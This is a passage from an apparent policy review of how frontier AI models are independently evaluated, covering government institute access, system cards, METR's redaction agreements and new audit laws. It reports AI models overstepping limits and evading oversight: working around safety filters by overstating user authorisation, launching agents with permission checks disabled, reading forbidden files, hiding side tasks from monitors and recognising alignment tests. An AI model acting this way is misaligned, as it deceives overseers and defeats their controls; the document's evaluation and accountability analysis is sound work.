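British law would also have limited reach. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but the leading developers are American and could launch later in Britain or not at all. A legal right would have helped most if Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons. It would have helped much less against the White House's request, because companies would have had to choose between British law and their own government's wishes. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher,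 2026) reported in October that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation. That could avoid the conflict, but only if the United States agreed to it.

The quality of access is also hard to legislate for. A company forced to give access could hand over the model on the last permitted day and skimp on the technical discussions that the AI Security Institute wants. A legal power would get the institute more models to test, but it would not improve the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute had a more basic doubt about these, because it thought they were easy to game and could not establish whether a product is safe in real conditions.

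It would not make more results public either, unless the law also required publication. Parliament could impose that duty without claiming any power over American companies. For example, it could require the institute to publish a short summary of each completed test within a few months of a model's launch, with sensitive details removed. Some developers might respond by submitting fewer models while access remains voluntary, so a duty to publish would work best alongside a right of access.

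## What do developers' system cards show, and what do they leave out?

A system card usually shows which dangers the developer tested for, many of the scores, and whether the developer thinks the model has crossed one of its own danger thresholds. It rarely shows what results would have changed that conclusion. Some cards disclose unflattering facts that no outsider could have found. But developers have released models before their cards were ready, or with no card.

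### Inside one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers two products built on the same trained model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against risky requests in biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

The table shows how much space each subject gets.

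| Subject | Pages | What Anthropic tried to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Could the model help make chemical or biological weapons, automate AI research, or act against its developer's wishes? |
| Hacking | 14 | How well does it attack software, and do the safeguards stop it? |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Does it refuse them, and does it treat people even-handedly? |
| Work as an agent | 13 | Will it carry out malicious tasks or obey instructions hidden in a web page? |
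| Alignment | 49 | Does it lie, cheat or evade oversight? |
| Welfare | 27 | Does it show signs of distress? |
| General abilities | 40 | How good is it at coding, mathematics, science and office work? |

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and developers ran 68% of the evaluations in system cards generally. For some weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed, because the finished model refused too many questions.

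### From a score to a judgement

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

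For known weapons, Anthropic used three automated tests and set a "notable" score for each. The first had two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the notable threshold of 0.80. On the second, a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The third was to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. The model succeeded with one of ten viruses, and even a "low concern" result required success with all ten.

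Anthropic concluded from these results that the model "may" cross CB-1. It states more definitely in the card's summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but on a later page it calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence. The wording makes little practical difference because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards either way. These include filters that check requests as they arrive and protection against theft of the model's weights.

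The judgement on new weapons matters more. For that judgement, Anthropic used two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, Mythos 5.1 studied measurements of RNA sequences and then designed better sequences. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people with strong skills in biology and machine learning. Mythos 5.1's designs would have placed in the top quarter of that group, and its predictions in the top tenth. In the other test, it outperformed a specialised AI model at predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly.

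The model therefore passed a notable score on both tests, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but insufficient evidence, and it also relied on experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. The experts reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, dismissed practical obstacles until challenged, and guessed at yields and doses.

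Another exercise was more concerning. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That comes close to what CB-2 describes, although protecting a crop is a different task from designing a weapon.

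No formula connects the scores to the verdict, which leaves developers a lot of room for judgment. In Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns, for example, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated, not human. Both objections are reasonable, but the use of simulated targets would cast equal doubt on a reassuring score.

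Anthropic also relied heavily on judgement to assess whether the model could automate AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up progress (Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace). The main evidence against replacement came from Anthropic's staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 every day and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic no longer runs many of its automated research tests, because recent models have beaten the best human scores. The card also relies on a risk report, and Anthropic removed many of its measurements of the pace of research from the public version.

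In hacking, the higher tier is for models that can run whole operations on their own and develop new kinds of attack. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.8 of the 16 flags on ExploitBench, a browser-attack test that the US institute has also used. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier because it had not yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack, but wrote that the model was getting closer to the higher tier.

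### Who makes the judgement?

Anthropic wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and decided whether the model had crossed the thresholds. Outside groups such as METR contributed evidence. METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days and concluded that it probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the next card, on Claude Opus 5.5, before METR approved the final text.

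Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict on weapons, CB-1 but not CB-2. So did the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up almost 80% from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. However, none of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

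In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews most major system cards, agreed with the verdict on weapons but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have changed it. Mowshowitz disagreed with the verdict on AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. A company looking for a doubling could reasonably read 1.9 as falling short, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had reached that threshold.

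The developer can also change the threshold itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help people develop new weapons, but now covers only models that can replace scarce experts, which is harder to achieve. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but called it a clarification in its system card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the policy. The new definition may be better, but a reader comparing an old card with a new one has to check that "not crossed" means the same thing in both.

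### Government findings in a company's words

On 25 September 2025, the US government announced that its testers had found security problems in OpenAI and Anthropic products. NIST's three-paragraph announcement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), says that the US institute's research with its UK counterpart led to "concrete security improvements". It does not name a product, describe a flaw or indicate how serious the flaws were. NIST told the public to "read the blog posts on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites" for those details.

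The companies' posts included some useful details. For example, OpenAI disclosed that the US institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The public learned of the flaws only after the danger had passed. But the companies decided how much to disclose, and NIST published no account of its own that could be used to check theirs.

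Whether a system card includes government results can depend on whether the government had access to the model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model on simulated computer networks. The contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card, published five weeks later, has no entry for the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and ITPro both reported that this was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to the institute beforehand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published while the White House was asking developers to hold back new models, named METR and a company called Frontier Design as outside testers. The Mythos 5.2 card, published after access resumed, has a section on the UK institute's tests.

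A system card can also describe a government finding less specifically than the original report did. Four weeks after the UK institute reported on the hacking test that reached the live internet, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the Mythos 5.1 card. The card's summary attributes the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The summary does not name the institute or mention that the incident affected real people.

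Anthropic disclosed much more in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, well above the institute's overall figure for all models, which works out at 8%. Anthropic examined the records of all nine runs and published its assessment alongside an independent report from the institute, so readers could compare the two accounts.

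### Shorter cards from OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's system cards are unusually long. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's April 2026 card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro was even thinner. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google gave a brief overview of its tests and often withheld the results. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, released the same month, had about 150 pages but also described several tests without giving results.

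These are one reader's opinions, and page counts are a poor measure of quality. A ten-page card that listed every score and explained how the developer got it would be more useful than a long one that omitted the key results. Checking each company's report against the same list of questions would be a better way to compare them.

### The STREAM study

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used STREAM as a checklist, a reporting standard that McCaslin and others had drawn up with experts from government, companies and civil society.

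STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what danger the test is relevant to
- how the testers built and scored it
- which version of the model they used and how they got the best out of it
- how well the model did, and how uncertain the score is
- how well people, or some other point of comparison, did
- what the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so no test has to meet them all. Two of the three researchers scored most tests separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

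| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long questions about biological risks | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology tasks (its best-reported test) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (its best-reported tests) | 5 of 19 |

These counts measure how well the reports explained the tests, not how good the tests were or how safe the models were. Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports available because some other companies had published too little to score, so the counts probably overstate how well the industry as a whole explains its tests.

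All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or specified a concrete result that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious for anyone trying to check a danger threshold. Mowshowitz found the same problem in Anthropic's card a year later.

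Smaller omissions could also mislead readers. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how dangerous it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was roughly level on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

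In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of that virology test. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more about troubleshooting virus experiments than o1. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and the test's makers recommended the harder version only after the report came out.

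Government reports were somewhat more informative on a broader checklist, but not consistently. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 for how well they explained the context of the tests. The joint reports by the UK and US institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each scored 1.25, against 0.89 for OpenAI's own o1 card. But an earlier report by the UK institute scored only 0.67, and Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 got the highest score, 1.44. Nearly all the reports were weak on what access the testers had and on who chose and paid them, both of which matter for independence.

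### What has changed since the study?

Anthropic's reporting has improved on several of STREAM's points. The Opus 4 report gave no margin of error for the virology questions, but the Mythos 5.1 card gives one. The newer card also defines what score would be notable on each automated test related to weapons. For the RNA task, it describes who the human participants were, how long they had, how much computing the model could use and how many attempts the model made. It also includes the full scale that experts used to rate the model's help.

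The Mythos 5.1 system card contains no sample question from the automated biology tests. It also doesn't say what result would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold, since Mythos 5.1 exceeded notable scores on both relevant tests without crossing it. Anthropic came closer to a checkable standard for AI research. It wrote that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85% on a private test of diagnosing problems its engineers had solved. A lower score is evidence that the model could not replace them, but outsiders cannot run the test.

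No comparable scoring of OpenAI's and Google's newer cards is known, so it is unclear whether they have improved as much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a broader audit covering results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, found that scores of all kinds remained hard to check. In 98.2% of cases, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a given model's result on a given benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Developers were also worse than outsiders at reporting the settings needed to repeat a test.

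### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a card. It told critics that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. A short card came out in April, and the fuller version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, three months after the release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its system card in August. Before the card came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not yet published the results.

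OpenAI's reply is more defensible than Google's. A model weaker than those already on sale is unlikely to add a new danger, but people can misuse a model even if its developer calls it experimental. In both cases, the company used a label it had chosen itself to explain the missing card. A late card also arrives after the decision it should inform. Laws now require some developers to publish such reports, so a missing or late report may be a legal matter as well as one of company policy.

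### What only the developer could disclose

System cards contain many findings that a company protecting its image would have left out. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic disclosed that the model was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5. During a test by an outside partner, the model exploited a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files it was not supposed to see. It was also better than its predecessors at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In one setting it succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview, which faced an older monitor.

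In tests as a coding and computer-use agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic reported this result in the summary at the front of the system card.

Outsiders could in principle have found some of these faults by testing the released models, but they could not have seen what happened inside the company before the launch. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other AI agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic reported such events in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million, and the summary does not give the total.

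Only the developer knows for certain what went into the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects the company's earlier statement that it trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. The company had also used the public test questions. The published scores may still be sound, because they came from a separate set of questions that the model had not trained on. But an outsider could not have discovered the mistake from the scores.

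Developers are also the main source of information about models they never release. Anthropic's August risk report covers two models, called only Model 1 and Model 2, that the company had no plans to release publicly. The company removed parts of the report before publication, and readers cannot tell how much the missing passages would change their understanding of the models.

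## Did private outside evaluators fill the gap?

Private evaluators filled part of the gap. METR, for example, has published findings about named American models, some of which cast doubt on the developer's account. But METR depends on developers' permission much as the government institutes do, and developers can usually cut confidential information from its reports. METR has been more open than the institutes about this problem. Its recent reports explain what the developer was allowed to change and whether important evidence is missing.

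### Access, money and time

Developers that work with METR give it free access to their models. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and raises its money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is roughly seven times the US institute's budget for the year, although the commitments may cover several years.

Other evaluators take developers' money. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations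 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns of a conflict of interest when a developer commissions and pays for its own evaluation, and cites this deal as an example.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common fund, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on the company it was testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start the fund. This would weaken any one company's influence over its evaluator, but the industry as a whole could still affect which work the fund paid for.

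The time evaluators get varies widely. METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's longest known stay at a developer lasted 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

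Some private evaluators have also seen material that a government tester did not. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have used the reasoning traces of the company's models, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The UK institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for its study of cheating.

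A test by Apollo shows why access to a model's traces matters. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so the scores alone gave no sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of those runs, the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. The model might therefore behave differently when it sees no sign of a test.

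### Testing with and without the developer's help

METR lists 15 reports on particular models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. It labels 12 as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had "no company involvement" and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the work on Mythos 5.1.

A partnership with a developer lets METR start testing before launch and see things that customers cannot. For example, its report on Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the day Anthropic released the model. Without a partnership, METR has to wait for the release and use the same access as the public, but it can publish without anyone's approval.

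The US institute's record looks similar, with reports on Chinese models and few on American ones. The president's plan directed the institute to write about China, but METR had no such order, so its list suggests that open weights also matter. This evidence is weak because METR could have tested released American models as an ordinary customer, and may have preferred the better access that a partnership offers.

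The partnerships also leave large gaps. None of the 12 is with Google, Meta or xAI, although METR has worked with Google DeepMind and Meta on other assessments. METR specialises in how well models work on their own, so its reports contain little about biological weapons. A developer may also want outside assessments for a narrower purpose than the public does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described them as a way, "where appropriate", to confirm developers' claims and supplement their expertise.

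Private testing continued when a developer shut out a government tester. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to submit its newest model to the UK institute while offering a private evaluator wide-ranging access. The public therefore got some outside evidence about that model, but from an evaluator Anthropic had chosen.

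### Who can change the text?

METR's agreements have varied a great deal, even within the same few months. The table shows four of them.

| Work | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Could redact its own confidential information or quietly withdraw, but could not veto the report | METR removed some supporting details |
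| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Could remove non-public information | METR also changed the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments |
| Review of Anthropic's account of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Could veto or redact | No redactions and only minor changes |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the best evidence |

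*OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the details of the second agreement. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than a thousand records of the agents' actions. They reported that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from omissions they identified.

Redactions can be harmless. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI six days before publication. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, wrote that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

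Under the first agreement in the table, the four companies gave METR their most capable internal models, whether or not the public could use them, and confidential information about how they monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down.

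METR also disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A company could have withdrawn early without the public learning that it had taken part.

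Neither government institute is known to have made a similar admission. METR's experience makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that fear of losing access also influenced the institutes, which need the same companies' cooperation. Governments have other ways to pressure a company, and a ministry may care less about being invited back than a non-profit whose main work depends on access.

METR has still published criticism of developers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes. METR told readers to rely on the first review, which kept its objections visible after Anthropic had responded to them.

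The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR had disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The critical reviews suggest that these ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher. SE Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

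### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

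OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar offer the same week. Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" on 22 September but said confidential information would still need to be protected.

Outside experts set conditions on 18 September, in a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens of people who signed it. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

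- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- direct access to the board
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities

The talks that followed were difficult. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the discussions. According to Stan's (2026) account of the story, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

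Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

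Even by Anthropic's own account, a new evaluator did not have the freedom that Amodei had promised a month earlier. A new firm probably does make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them with only a right to comment on a draft. A right to approve the report also lets Anthropic suppress accurate findings.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its assessments. The company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company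 could still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

The announcement is weak evidence that publicity forced Anthropic to give way. METR staff had been working at the company since August, and the talks had reportedly progressed before the story appeared. Anthropic's older terms also took a while to disappear. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR on 20 October under an earlier agreement that gave Anthropic a veto, though they expected different terms in future.

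### What the new terms allowed

On 5 November METR published the results of its 11 weeks at Anthropic. It had interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based the estimate on scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

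Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that they had freely shared their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions, and the report included a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

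The access still let METR make a finding that outsiders could not have made. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

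The difference mattered because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact information from this review too, and the criticism still appeared.

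### The argument over trade secrets

Like the governments, Anthropic cites misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons for keeping some information private. It described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety concern, because if Anthropic has found a way to use AI to speed up AI research, publishing the method could help less careful companies do the same.

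Embedded evaluators could also take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reported proposals to guard against this by having company staff watch the evaluators at work and by barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees may be less frank in an interview if a colleague is listening, and the ban would make it harder for one team to assess several companies in a single exercise, as METR did in early 2026.

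Evaluators reply that they can keep secrets without giving up control of their findings. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, shares the most sensitive only with the researchers who need it, and refers to unreleased models only by code names. These measures reduce the risk of leaks but cannot remove it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

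The harder problem is that a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep data on how quickly they are improving their models secret, but readers need that data to judge METR's main conclusion.

One safeguard is to have the outside evaluator review the developer's redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR assessed both the redactions and the company's arguments. Readers still cannot see the redacted passages, but they no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.

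### Minimum conditions and tiered publication

The AI Evaluator Forum already had a standard, AEF-1, before its September letter. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. It is voluntary, so it works only if developers accept it or evaluators turn down work that falls short. Few evaluators can turn down that work, because the developers are the only companies with frontier models. Anthropic's October terms met some of the conditions in the forum's letter, such as employee-like access and the use of several evaluators, but Anthropic's right to redact limited the evaluators' freedom to publish.

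Tiered publication would give some readers more detail than others. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and share enough information for readers to judge a test's quality and limits. Evaluators could still withhold hazardous details, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute.

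The public could read the conclusions of METR's November report, but only METR and Anthropic could see the full evidence. A government institute or a second evaluator could also be allowed to read the redacted evidence and report whether it supported the conclusions. Anthropic's commercial secrets would stay private, and the public would no longer depend on one outside group's judgement. But Anthropic would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

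### New laws on independent verification

Several American states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026. Illinois will require large developers to be audited, and California will decide who is qualified to conduct audits.

| Law | Who must act | Requirement | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary | From 1 January 2028 |
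| California SB 813 | Groups seeking official status as independent verification organisations | Show the state their expertise, independence and documented methods | Designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state | By 2029 |

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It is the strongest of these laws because the developers it covers cannot decline an audit. But the developer still commissions the auditor, and the public is entitled to see only a summary. A compliance audit may also show that a company followed its procedures but not test whether its model is dangerous.

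SB 813, which California passed in September, does not require developers to undergo evaluation, so it would not have helped an evaluator that a company had turned away. Designation under the law could still give customers and courts a reason to trust some evaluators over others. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia is studying whether the idea is workable.

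A European Union code of practice already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The definition of "qualified" was still under discussion in June, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject.

Two proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws. A draft bill from June would have the US institute license private organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Either would give private evaluators a firmer position than a company's invitation does, but the government would decide who could evaluate the models.

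## How far can a developer's report on its own model be believed?

A developer's warning about its own model usually deserves more trust than its reassurance, because most companies have more reason to hide a danger than to invent one. The difference is smaller when an alarming result also helps the company attract customers or win favourable rules. Readers can learn very little from a government institute's silence about a model, because they rarely know whether the institute tested it or was free to publish the result.

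### When silence is bad news

Economists have long studied sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the label, print a minimum such as "at least six", or leave the label blank. The seller cannot get away with lying, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label.

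A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a blank label means fewer than 100, so a seller with 99 does better by printing the number. The same goes for a seller with 98, and so on down to an empty box. Buyers should therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty, and that a label reading "at least six" means exactly six. Economists call this process unravelling. It works even when there is only one seller and no competition.

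Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data but not falsify it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any missing information is very unfavourable. The salesman does best against such a buyer by revealing everything.

In practice, developers leave many results out of their system cards and still find plenty of customers. If readers instead assumed the worst about any missing result, governments would only need to punish lying. A developer that published its hacking results, for example, would also publish its biology results unless they were as bad as readers would otherwise assume.

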